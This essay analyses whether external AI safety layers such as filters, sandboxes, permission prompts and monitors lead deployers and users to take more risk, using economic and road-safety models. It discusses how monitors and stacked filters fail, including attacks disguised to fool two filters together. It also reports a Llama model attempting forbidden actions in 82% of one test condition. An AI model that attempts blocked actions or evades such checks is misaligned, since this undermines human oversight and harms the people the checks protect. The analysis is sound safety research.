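# Do external safety layers lead deployers and users to take more risk with AI systems?

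## What a safety layer is, and how more risk-taking could cancel its benefit

An external safety layer is a safeguard added around an AI model rather than trained into it. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a prompt that asks the user to approve an action, and a person who reviews the model's work before it takes effect. Deployers, the organisations that put AI systems into use whether or not they built the model, add these layers because training alone does not make a model reliably safe.

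Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. The idea is best known from road safety, where researchers have argued for decades over whether drivers with better brakes and seat belts drive faster. In a lecture to injury-prevention workers, Hedlund described the hypothesis as people using up the added safety through riskier actions. With AI, the worry is that deployers might choose riskier models or test them less, and that users might delegate more work and check less of it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past technological disasters for AI, already applies the seat-belt argument to AI, but on this point it cites a 1992 work by the sociologist Bruno Latour rather than a measurement.

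### The layers and the model inside them

A content filter scans the text going into or coming out of a model and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and are somewhat vulnerable to deliberate attack.

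A sandbox limits what a system can access or change. It matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or send messages without a person carrying out each step. An agent in a sandbox may be unable to post to the internet or change files outside one folder. This limits the damage its mistakes can do, but also prevents it from doing jobs that require access beyond the sandbox.

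Permission prompts don't limit what an agent can do, but they require a person to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans leave that decision to an automated check unless the user chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user for approval at run time, 16 limit access to folders, services or networks, and 14 have rules written by the user.

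Monitors watch a running system for signs of trouble. They can track its inputs and outputs, its internal computations, or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring mainly detects problems, so it lowers risk only if an alert leads to a timely response, such as a human review or a rollback. In human review, a person checks or can overrule what the system does. This is often impractical where decisions come too fast, as in a chat service with millions of users.

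Each of these layers misses some hazards, so developers stack them, a strategy known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard that passes through a hole in one slice will probably hit the next. The analogy assumes that the holes do not line up and that nobody weakens one layer because there are others behind it. The second assumption is at issue here.

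Developers can also build safety into the model itself by removing hazardous material from the training data, rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or training the model on attacks until it refuses them. An external layer doesn't change the model, so the model may still attempt actions that the layer blocks. In one test condition of the 2026 study *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden action in 82% of cases, and the action took effect in 41%. Counting only completed actions would have missed half of the attempts. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety engineers in older industries put safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people can ignore instructions.

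### Counting the harm

A simple product keeps the possible changes in behaviour apart:

expected harm = actions delegated × share that are dangerous × share of those that pass every check

The number of delegated actions is the exposure, like miles driven, and users raise it when they hand over more work. A deployer raises the share of those actions that are dangerous by choosing a less reliable model or by testing too little to find its faults. Users can also raise it by delegating riskier jobs, such as changes to a live database. The share of dangerous actions that get past all the checks depends on each check's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through. If the checks fail independently, this share is the product of their miss rates. People raise it when they skim what they used to read or loosen a sandbox to save time.

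The offset measures how much of a layer's expected benefit such changes use up:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction had behaviour stayed the same)

At an offset of 0%, the layer reduces harm as much as its designers expected. At 100% it doesn't reduce harm at all, and above 100% it increases harm. The offset is negative if people become more careful once the layer is there. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans used the same accounting in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), writing the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if behaviour stayed the same. The offset is therefore −f.

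Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions, of which 1% are dangerous, and a human reviewer catches half of the dangerous ones, so five harms result. The deployer then adds an independent filter that catches 80% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer still catches half, one harm remains, so the expected reduction is four.

| Situation | Dangerous actions | Share that pass | Harms | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
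| Reviewer alone, 1,000 actions | 10 | 50% | 5 | – |
| Filter added, behaviour unchanged | 10 | 20% × 50% = 10% | 1 | 0% |
| Reviewer now catches only 10% | 10 | 20% × 90% = 18% | 1.8 | 20% |
| Delegation also doubles, to 2,000 | 20 | 18% | 3.6 | 65% |
| Delegation triples instead, to 3,000 | 30 | 18% | 5.4 | 110% |

The figures are invented, but a sharp drop in the reviewer's catch rate is plausible. In a test that Anthropic commissioned before it changed Claude Code's default, testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89%.

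Careless review does little damage in this example. If the reviewer stopped looking altogether, two harms would get through and the offset would be 25%. Neglect alone cannot make a filter backfire if the filter catches more than the reviewer used to. For the filter to backfire, exposure or the dangerous share has to grow, and with the reviewer catching only 10%, the break-even point is about 2.8 times the original delegation. A deployer who switched to a model with three times the dangerous share would reach the same 5.4 harms without getting any extra work done.

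The product counts every harm equally, so a deleted scratch file weighs as much as a leaked customer database unless one adds weights for severity. It also assumes that the checks fail independently, which may not be true in practice. If the filter blocked everything the reviewer would have caught, two harms would remain with both checks in place instead of one, and the reviewer's attention would make no difference.

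### Why people might take more risk

Evans objected to the term "risk compensation" as a name for the whole phenomenon, because it builds an explanation into the description. The objection is sound, because a drop in checking in the usage logs after a filter is added could have several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

In risk compensation proper, a person believes the danger has fallen and gives up some of the added safety for speed or convenience. It should therefore depend on how protected people think they are, whether or not they are right, and it should fade if they learn that the filter is weak. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, reviews Hedlund's conditions for it: people must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change what they do, and they must be free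 to change it. An output filter that runs silently on a company's servers fails the first condition for most users. The deployer who paid for the filter knows about it, so any compensation by the deployer should show up in how it chooses and tests models. Vrolix also reports a view, common in the road safety literature, that people respond more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that reduce the harm accidents cause. If that were also true of AI, people would respond more to filters than to backups.

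Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until they return to a fixed target level of risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation, in which behaviours push objective risk in opposite directions, from homeostasis, a supposed psychological mechanism that holds *perceived* risk steady. If the mechanism existed and perceptions were accurate, riskier behaviour would offset close to 100% of a safety measure's benefit, the figure the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 for American car-safety rules. Risk compensation alone does not imply an offset of any particular size.

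Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss if something goes wrong. In the standard example, a driver with full insurance has less reason to be careful, and the insurer cannot see how the driver behaves. Moral hazard does not depend on feeling safe. A deployer whose filter supplier promised to pay for any damage might test less even while believing the filter to be mediocre. It would test more again if the promise lapsed, but not if it merely got better information about the filter.

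Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. It comes from a long run of uneventful use and doesn't require a calculation about risk or a change in who bears the losses. It should therefore build up over weeks of use and drop after a visible failure. It can also develop without a new safety layer, if the model itself becomes more reliable. Automation bias is a related tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. When a filter checks material first, the reviewer takes the absence of a warning to mean that the material is safe. The reviewer therefore still catches the problems the filter flags but misses the ones it passes, which gives the errors a recognisable pattern.

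Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when repeated prompts lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. That figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because if 1% of actions were dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer would still approve 99%. Only a test with known dangerous actions can distinguish an inattentive reviewer from an attentive one who has little to refuse.

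Fatigue and compensation can have opposite effects on how well users read prompts. A filter that clears routine actions leaves the user with fewer prompts. If fatigue was the problem, the user should now read the remaining ones better, and the offset could turn negative, adding to the filter's benefit. If the user relaxes because the filter is there, they will read them worse. Wang and colleagues also describe users who tire of prompts and click "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions with no routine way of narrowing them again. Users may do this without feeling any safer than before.

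### A positive offset is not always a mistake

A driver with better brakes can drive faster and get home sooner. Vrolix repeats an argument from the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham that offsetting behaviour "is not irrational", since people sensibly take somewhat more risk for its benefits when the expected harm falls. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, reserves "disinhibition" for people who lose their self-restraint about a risk, for instance because they are drunk, and "risk compensation" for people who accept a risk, as they estimate it, in return for benefits they expect.

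In the example above, the filter backfires because harms rise from 5 to 5.4, but actions also rise from 1,000 to 3,000, so harm per action falls by almost two-thirds. Compared with having no filter, the user gains 2,000 actions with 0.4 extra harms, which is worthwhile if 5,000 actions are worth more than avoiding one harm. Compared with having the filter and keeping the old habits, the same 2,000 actions bring 4.4 extra harms, which is worthwhile only if about 450 actions are worth more than avoiding one harm. The first comparison is relevant to deciding whether to install the filter, and the second to deciding whether to try to hold behaviour steady afterwards.

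Taking more risk can be a bad decision even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm. The user may get the benefit while others bear the harm, as when an agent leaks other people's data. The user may also overestimate the filter and accept a risk they would have refused had they known how well it works. Ziosi and colleagues raise a similar concern about deployers: safeguards that attackers can easily undo may create unjustified confidence and lead to releases that the real reduction in risk does not support.

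### What evidence can show

A study can find that behaviour changed without showing that the safeguard caused the change or that total harm rose, and few studies establish all three. A formal model can show that a safeguard could backfire, and under what assumptions, but not how much people's behaviour would change. An experiment that assigns a safeguard at random can establish the cause, but usually over a short period and with little at stake. Usage records come from real work, but people choose their own settings there, and cautious users may choose differently from the start. Surveys can add what people believe about their protection, which usage records omit, but people are bad at noticing their own inattention.

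Good evidence that people changed their behaviour often doesn't show whether the change cancelled a safety measure's benefit. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone-location data and the different dates on which US states and counties ordered people to wear masks. People under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more. The staggered dates give fair grounds for thinking that the orders caused these changes. The researchers could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall, because that depends on both the extra outings and how well the masks worked.

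Injury records have the opposite problem, because they measure harm directly but don't show what caused it. Evans recounts a five-year comparison in which drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Much of the gap arose because more people used the painted crosswalks, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans attributed this higher risk to a false sense of security among pedestrians, which is plausible, but collision counts don't show how safe pedestrians felt.

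## Models of one decision-maker who is made safer

Pedestrians may take less care on a painted crosswalk because they overestimate how well the paint protects them. They may also judge the danger correctly and use some of the added safety to cross faster. Economists model this second possibility as a choice between safety and something else a person wants. The simplest models describe a single person or firm whose activity an outsider makes safer. In these models, riskier behavior can cancel anywhere from none of the safety gain to well over 100% of it, depending on what the person or firm wants and how the safety measure works.

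### Trading safety for speed

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules make accidents less harmful to drivers and so lead them to take more risk. In his model, a driver trades safety against "driving intensity", meaning anything that makes driving quicker or more fun but also more dangerous. Engineers who forecast the benefit of a seat belt assume that intensity will stay the same. Peltzman expected drivers to choose more of it, because extra speed now reduces their safety by less.

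LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, puts numbers on this. The car's safety features, S, determine how much intensity the driver gets for a given risk of an accident:

intensity = S × risk

The driver then chooses the risk that maximises (1 − risk) × intensity. With S = 1, the best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The risks are unrealistically high to make the graphs readable.) If S doubles, the driver could keep the old intensity at a risk of only 25%, but prefers to double the intensity and leave the risk at 50%. The offset is therefore exactly 100%.

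Two effects cancel out here. Each unit of intensity now adds less risk, which encourages the driver to trade safety for intensity, but the driver is also better off overall and can have more of both. They cancel exactly only because of the formula for the driver's preferences. Suppose the driver soon has enough speed, so the value of intensity levels off as intensity ÷ (1 + intensity). Doubling S then lowers the risk from 41% to 37%, compared with 21% if driving had stayed the same, and the offset is 77%. Now suppose being unhurt has some value even without driving, so the driver maximises (1 − risk) × (intensity + 0.5). Doubling S then raises the risk from 25% to 37.5%, and the offset is 200%. All three drivers are rational, and LibreTexts concludes that only data can show how large the offset is.

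The size of the offset also depends on how a measure works. Vrolix describes a version of the model, due to Dulisse, in which a measure adds the same amount of safety whatever the driver does. Driving faster still reduces safety by as much as before, so the driver has no new reason to trade safety for speed. The driver would normally use part of the added safety to drive faster and keep the rest, so the offset would be between 0% and 100%. An AI filter, by contrast, usually reduces the risk of each additional action that a user delegates. If it catches 80% of dangerous actions, it also removes 80% of the expected harm from each additional action, so delegating more adds less risk than it would without the filter.

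Even a driver who ends up safer can make other people less safe. A seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they face more risk if the driver goes faster.

### Returning to a target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, went much further and claimed that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Accidents affect how much danger people perceive, and people then become bolder or more careful until the perceived danger matches the level they accept again. A slow thermostat lets the temperature swing more widely, but the average changes only if somebody resets the dial. By the same logic, better brakes could reduce accidents for a while, but a lasting reduction would require people to accept less risk, for instance because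 accident-free driving is rewarded.

Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size, but Wilde's implies an offset of about 100% in the long run, unless people permanently misjudge the danger. If Wilde's theory applied to AI, a filter that removed 80% of the harm per action would eventually lead people to delegate about five times as much or take equivalent risks in other ways.

The theory concerns accidents per hour or per person, so a fall in accidents per mile does not refute it. It also allows for people compensating in unrelated parts of their lives. In a hypothetical example in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a new cigarette is half as deadly as existing ones. Smokers smoke twice as many, fewer of them quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. People then give up other unhealthy habits, and the overall death rate from lifestyle stays about the same. A study of smoking alone would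 find an offset above 100%, while a study of only the other habits would find people becoming more careful.

This makes the theory hard to test. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, point out that before-and-after studies of particular behaviours, such as speed, address only half of the question. Vrolix adds that Wilde does not explain how to measure the target. Without a separate measurement, a defender of the theory can attribute any lasting fall in accidents to a lower target. That explanation protects the prediction of 100%, which should otherwise be easy to refute, from most contrary evidence.

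### When more safety work lowers the chance of survival

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell applied the same kind of reasoning to an AI lab. In his model, C stands for how capable the lab's system is or how widely the lab deploys it, and S stands for the amount of safety work. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the lab values at zero, or does no harm. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), so it falls as C rises and rises with S. If all goes well, the lab's utility is C + k, where k is the value it places on surviving without any AI. The lab's expected utility is therefore:

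expected utility = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Outsiders set S, and the lab then chooses C. More capability makes a good outcome better but also less likely. At the best choice the two effects balance, so the derivative with respect to C is zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the second must be, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the lab chooses C = 0 and builds nothing dangerous. Otherwise, putting the best C back into the survival formula gives:

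survival = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is zero, the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, survival becomes less likely as S rises. Survival becomes more likely as S rises only if k is negative, which means the lab regards life without AI as worse than the catastrophe.

The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with C capped at 3.

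| Safety work, S | C, no limit | Survival | C, capped at 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

At S = 1 the technology is too dangerous to use, so nothing goes wrong. Trammell's analogy is that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today. When S rises from 2 to 4, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78 if the lab left C unchanged. But the lab changes C, and survival falls to 0.47, an offset of 178%.

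The lab's expected utility rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, because the gain from greater capability outweighs the lower chance of survival.

The lab in the model does no safety work of its own, so the model leaves out the possibility that a lab would do less of it when outsiders do more. Trammell calls this reduction "crowding out" and reserves "risk compensation" for the increase in C. A deployer that tested its AI system less because it had bought a filter would be an example of crowding out, which would add to the offset in the table.

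### Limits on what more risk can buy

With the cap, survival falls as S rises to 4, where the lab reaches the highest C it can use. Survival then recovers because the lab can no longer turn extra safety into extra capability. The offset is 71% over the whole range from S = 2 to S = 8, but it is far above 100% up to S = 4 and zero after that.

Trammell explains the cap by comparing aviation with motor racing. If an airline flew as recklessly as it could, its passengers would save only a little money and a few minutes, so the airline has little reason to trade away extra safety. A racing driver can nearly always use extra safety to go faster, and going slightly faster can greatly improve the chance of winning, which is partly why researchers have studied compensation in racing. Trammell thinks a hard cap is unrealistic because it makes the response stop suddenly, and expects a small response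 to remain even close to the limit.

The cap on how much a user delegates to an AI agent depends on the job. Someone who uses an agent to tidy a folder of photographs has nothing more to delegate once that is done, but a software company with years of unfinished work might delegate more each time safety improves.

The results also depend on the survival formula. One reader of Trammell's model objected that some uses of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, so survival should not start to fall as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell replied with the formula 1 − C²/S, which is flat at the start. With k = 0, survival is two-thirds for any S, so the offset is still complete. With a positive k, survival falls from nearly 1 towards two-thirds as S grows.

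Another of his alternatives, S/(C + S), changes the results more than he suggests. Once S exceeds k, the lab always gains from more capability, so it has no best choice unless capability is capped. With k = 1 and C capped at 3, the lab jumps to the cap as soon as S passes 1, and survival drops from 1 to about 0.25. Survival then climbs to 0.40 at S = 2 and 0.57 at S = 4. Doubling S from 2 to 4 therefore improves survival under this formula but lowers it under the original. Both formulas give a U-shape, but nobody knows which of them, if either, describes a real AI system, so a deployer can't use the model to determine which side of the U it is on.

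In both formulas, people compensate when a measure reduces the danger of doing more. A measure that removed a fixed risk, the same at every level of C, would multiply the chance of survival by a constant and leave the lab's best choice unchanged. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that mainly protects the systems a lab would have deployed anyway, without making more dangerous ones attractive. A sandbox that works only for jobs inside one folder comes close to this, but a general filter does not, because it also covers bigger and riskier jobs.

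### Overestimating the protection

So far we have assumed that the lab knows how safe its system is. Suppose instead that it believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, S = 2 and no cap, it picks C = 3 instead of 1, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. The lab takes too much risk, but an increase in S still moves survival in the same direction as before.

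Overestimating each *improvement* is worse. If the lab thinks that doubling S makes the system four times as safe, it raises C from 0 to 3 to 15 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, and survival falls from 1 to 0.22 to 0.02. If the lab instead underestimates improvements, thinking that four times the safety work makes the system only twice as safe, survival never falls below 0.78. With a cap, overestimation may do no harm. For example, at S = 8 and a cap of 3, a lab that thinks it has twice its real protection makes the same choice as one that knows its real protection.

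A deployer adding an external safety layer, such as a filter, can therefore make two errors. It may be too optimistic about its system in general, or it may overestimate how much protection the filter adds. Only the second error makes adding the filter more likely to backfire. Another reader suggested telling people how little a measure has achieved when they overestimate it. Trammell similarly favours safety work whose benefits people underestimate, although a supplier has little reason to understate a filter's benefits in its advertising.

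### Is anyone holding back?

Compensation can happen only if safety concerns are currently holding people back. According to one reply to Trammell's model, AI developers were not showing such restraint and perhaps never would. If they are already going as fast as they can, extra safety work cannot speed them up, so its full benefit remains. The reply accepted that safety work could backfire in a future where everyone was holding back, but argued that much of this work also helps people agree on how large the risks are. That agreement makes it less likely that one overconfident developer will press ahead alone.

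Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint in 2024, when he considered even the most advanced systems neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks. A developer would then have strong reasons both to increase capability and to wait, so new safety work could greatly affect its choice. He also expected that, in most cases, extra risk-taking would offset only part of the safety gain, because developers who aren't holding back have no restraint to relax and others take time to respond.

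Vrolix reports a similar idea from road safety research, Elvik's hypothesis that a measure is more likely to change people's behaviour if they had already adapted to the risk it reduces. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when the road is widened, but drivers who never slowed down have no caution to give up. This suggests looking at restraint user by user. Even if developers are building as fast as they can, a programmer who refuses to let an agent change a live database might allow it once a new filter is added. A colleague who already lets the agent do everything can only benefit from the filter.

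### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could make things worse even if nobody chooses to take more risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher without preventing the fall. If she falls now, she breaks a few bones, and if she falls later, she may die, so a bystander should refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

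1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. One should not do something that one expects to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilising surgical instruments and using aircraft checklists from this conclusion, because these don't obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle with an implausible conclusion, and ask which premise its critics would reject.

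The first premise is doubtful, and the argument depends heavily on it. If chalk doubles the damage from a fall, it is still worth giving as long as it more than halves the chance that the climber ever falls. The chalk can help make up for the extra height unless a fall is certain or nearly certain. Cappelen and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, which destruction does not. They add that even if AI improved safety and the capacity for harm equally, a brief imbalance could be enough to cause a disaster.

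Those arguments make it plausible that some risk will remain each year. Whether failure is inevitable depends on how quickly that risk shrinks. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of failure over a century, and the chance approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the total chance of failure never reaches 19%. The climber could also stop, as Trammell's lab does when it chooses C = S − k. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose not to build extremely powerful systems. Their argument works best if AI keeps becoming more powerful whatever anyone decides.

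The second premise is plausible for a system whose reach keeps growing, but it has exceptions. A climber already high enough to die from a fall can't make the fall more deadly by going higher. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would stop applying beyond such a point, though they doubt that AI has one. The damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access, and a deployer can limit that access even as the model becomes more powerful.

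They also discuss handles fixed to the rock, a safeguard that their argument doesn't count against. Handles would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She might climb higher and still expect a less harmful fall. A sandbox is more like the handles than the chalk, because it blocks some dangerous actions and limits the damage from others. A filter that stops small, frequent failures but misses the rare large ones is more like the chalk.

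Another weakness is that the premises concern only the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues offer a counterexample themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and a bystander can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but it is obviously right. They reply that nobody can be as sure of a final AI catastrophe as the bystander is of the attack on the city. This reply is in tension with their first premise, although a failure that kills 10,000 people is a lower threshold than the end of humanity. They add that an AI industry with fewer accidents might attract more money and reach the catastrophe sooner. That could happen, but it would depend on how investors respond to safety, which somebody would have to measure.

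For the everyday failures of AI agents, such as deleted files and leaked data, the total harm matters more than the first failure. If a filter reduces ten failures a year to one and the remaining failure is three times as bad, the harm still falls by 70%. People can also learn from small failures. Cappelen and colleagues respond to a related point about learning by applying their argument separately to each climb, which assumes that climbers learn nothing from one climb that helps them on the next.

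The third premise bears most directly on external safety layers. A filter makes the first serious failure happen at a higher level of power only if deployers start using more powerful models, or give models more access, before the filter fails. They might do so because they feel protected, or because they had already planned to. In the second case, the chalk problem could arise without risk compensation.

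### Who is in a position to compensate?

Hedlund's four conditions (noticing the measure, being affected by it, having a motive to change and being free to do so) are a more practical guide to where compensation is likely. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, similarly says that people need both a motive and an opportunity to adapt. The conditions do not give the size of the offset, but they help to distinguish between a filter that runs out of sight and an approval prompt.

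The first condition explains why some car safety features seem to change driving and others don't. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes "invite" people to drive faster, while shatterproof windscreens do not. A filter that users don't know about is like the windscreen. But if it prevents accidents for months, users may conclude that the agent is reliable and give it more to do. They would then be responding to their experience of the agent, much as Wilde's drivers respond to the accident rate.

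The second condition covers a measure's effects on how safe a person feels, how physically easy a task is, and the person's attitude to it. A hidden filter that rarely blocks anything has none of these effects on the user directly. A permission prompt interrupts the user's work, and it may make the user feel less safe by reminding them that the agent could do damage. Such a user could become more careful, which would make the offset negative. Another user might take the prompt as proof that nothing serious can happen without permission, and let the agent attempt riskier jobs.

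With either safeguard, users still have a motive to take more risk, because delegating work saves them time. The approval prompt adds a second motive, because users save time by clicking "approve" without reading it.

How users can respond to a filter depends on who controls the agent's settings. If an employer fixes which files and tools an agent can use, employees can't respond by widening the agent's access, though they can still give it more work within those limits. Users who control their own settings can do either. Both groups can nearly always decide how carefully to read a prompt, because an employer can't enforce attention the way it can block access to a folder.

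That freedom directly threatens the protection from the prompt, which prevents harm only if the user notices what is wrong and refuses. A user who approves everything loses the prompt's entire benefit, even without delegating any more work. The filter still catches the same share of dangerous actions when the user stops paying attention.

A deployer meets all four conditions even when its users never see the filter. It knows the filter is there, has fewer incidents to deal with, saves money if it can use a cheaper model or test less, and usually chooses the model and the amount of testing itself. Hiding a filter from users may therefore prevent them from compensating for it, but it does not prevent the deployer from doing so.

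## Models in which several parties share responsibility for safety

Deployers often add filters to models they bought from another company, and may do so only because a regulator requires it. Each party pays for its own precautions, but the others share the benefit. One party can therefore respond to another's safeguard by doing less itself, without feeling any safer or misjudging the danger. In Trammell's model, a lab that lets its risk rise gets the outcome it wants, but when several parties each act sensibly, they can all end up worse off than they would under a binding agreement.

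### A safety rule for only one company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer chooses the model's safety and performance, and the specialist can improve both before selling the product. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

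The mechanism is easiest to see in a version with safety alone. Suppose that revenue equals the final safety level, f, and the companies split it evenly. The developer builds in safety b at a cost of b², and the specialist raises it from b to f at a cost of (f − b)²:

developer's profit = f/2 − b²

specialist's profit = f/2 − (f − b)²

Without a floor, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer builds in, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each unit the developer builds in therefore raises the final level by one unit, and the developer also stops at 0.25, so the final level is 0.5.

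Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. If the developer builds in no safety, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49, and it will do so because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer would lose 0.005 in revenue but save 0.0625 in costs, so it builds in none, and final safety falls to 0.49.

That is a small fall, but with an even split, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the lowest floors in that range cause the largest falls. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saves.

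| Developer's floor | Specialist's floor | Developer builds in | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floors on the specialist alone lower safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each receives a share. The range of harmful floors shrinks as the developer's share falls, and runs from 0.45 to 0.5 when the developer gets a fifth of the revenue.

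A strong safety floor on the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. With floors on both companies, safety is just as high and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each company receives half of the revenue from the other's safety work, so each would like the other to do more. They could promise to do more, but the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking its promise unless regulation made the promise binding.

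Laufer and colleagues also solved almost 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Weak floors on the specialist backfired in these versions too. In one set of examples, when only the specialist faced a floor, the developer put all its effort into performance and left the specialist to make the product safe.

Trammell calls this crowding out. A deployer under a weak rule might comply by adding filters and human reviewers, and the model's developer might then spend less on safety training. That depends on why developers make models safe. In the game, they do it only because safer products earn more. A developer that worries about lawsuits or its reputation would have other reasons to keep spending on it. To apply the result to AI markets, researchers would need to measure how much revenue a developer gains from a safer model, and whether it cuts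 safety training when its customers take on safety duties.

### Backups that fail together

In the regulation game, safety is a single total, so the specialist's work can fully replace the developer's. Real safeguards may overlap or interfere with each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials sent more guards to nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Backups can fail together, people shirk when others are on watch, and operators may use the added safety margin to run the system harder.

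An extra safeguard sometimes adds a new danger. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* repeats two of Sagan's examples. Two more engines protect an aircraft against losing all its engines, but they also raise the chance that one explodes and brings the aircraft down. More guards raise the chance that one of them is an infiltrator. If each guard has a 1% chance of being one, the chance of having at least one is about 10% with ten guards and 18% with twenty. An AI monitor that can read private files also gives attackers one more system to take over.

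Other backups add no new danger but miss the same cases as the safeguards they support. Yellman (2006) thought that an earlier article had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. *Redundancy in Designs* distinguishes failures that trigger one another from failures with a common outside cause. In an AI system, a filter that breaks down could cause a human reviewer to fail by flooding them with work, while a disguise that fools two filters at once would be a common cause.

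Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 10% × 10% = 1% get past both. Now suppose that attackers disguise one dangerous action in ten, and that each filter misses 82% of the disguised actions and 2% of the others. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 10%:

10% × 82% + 90% × 2% = 10%

Even if the filters fail independently within each group, the share that gets past both is now:

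10% × 82% × 82% + 90% × 2% × 2% ≈ 6.8%

This is almost seven times the share one gets by multiplying the overall miss rates. For two filters with the same miss rate m, and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the general formula is:

share that passes both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

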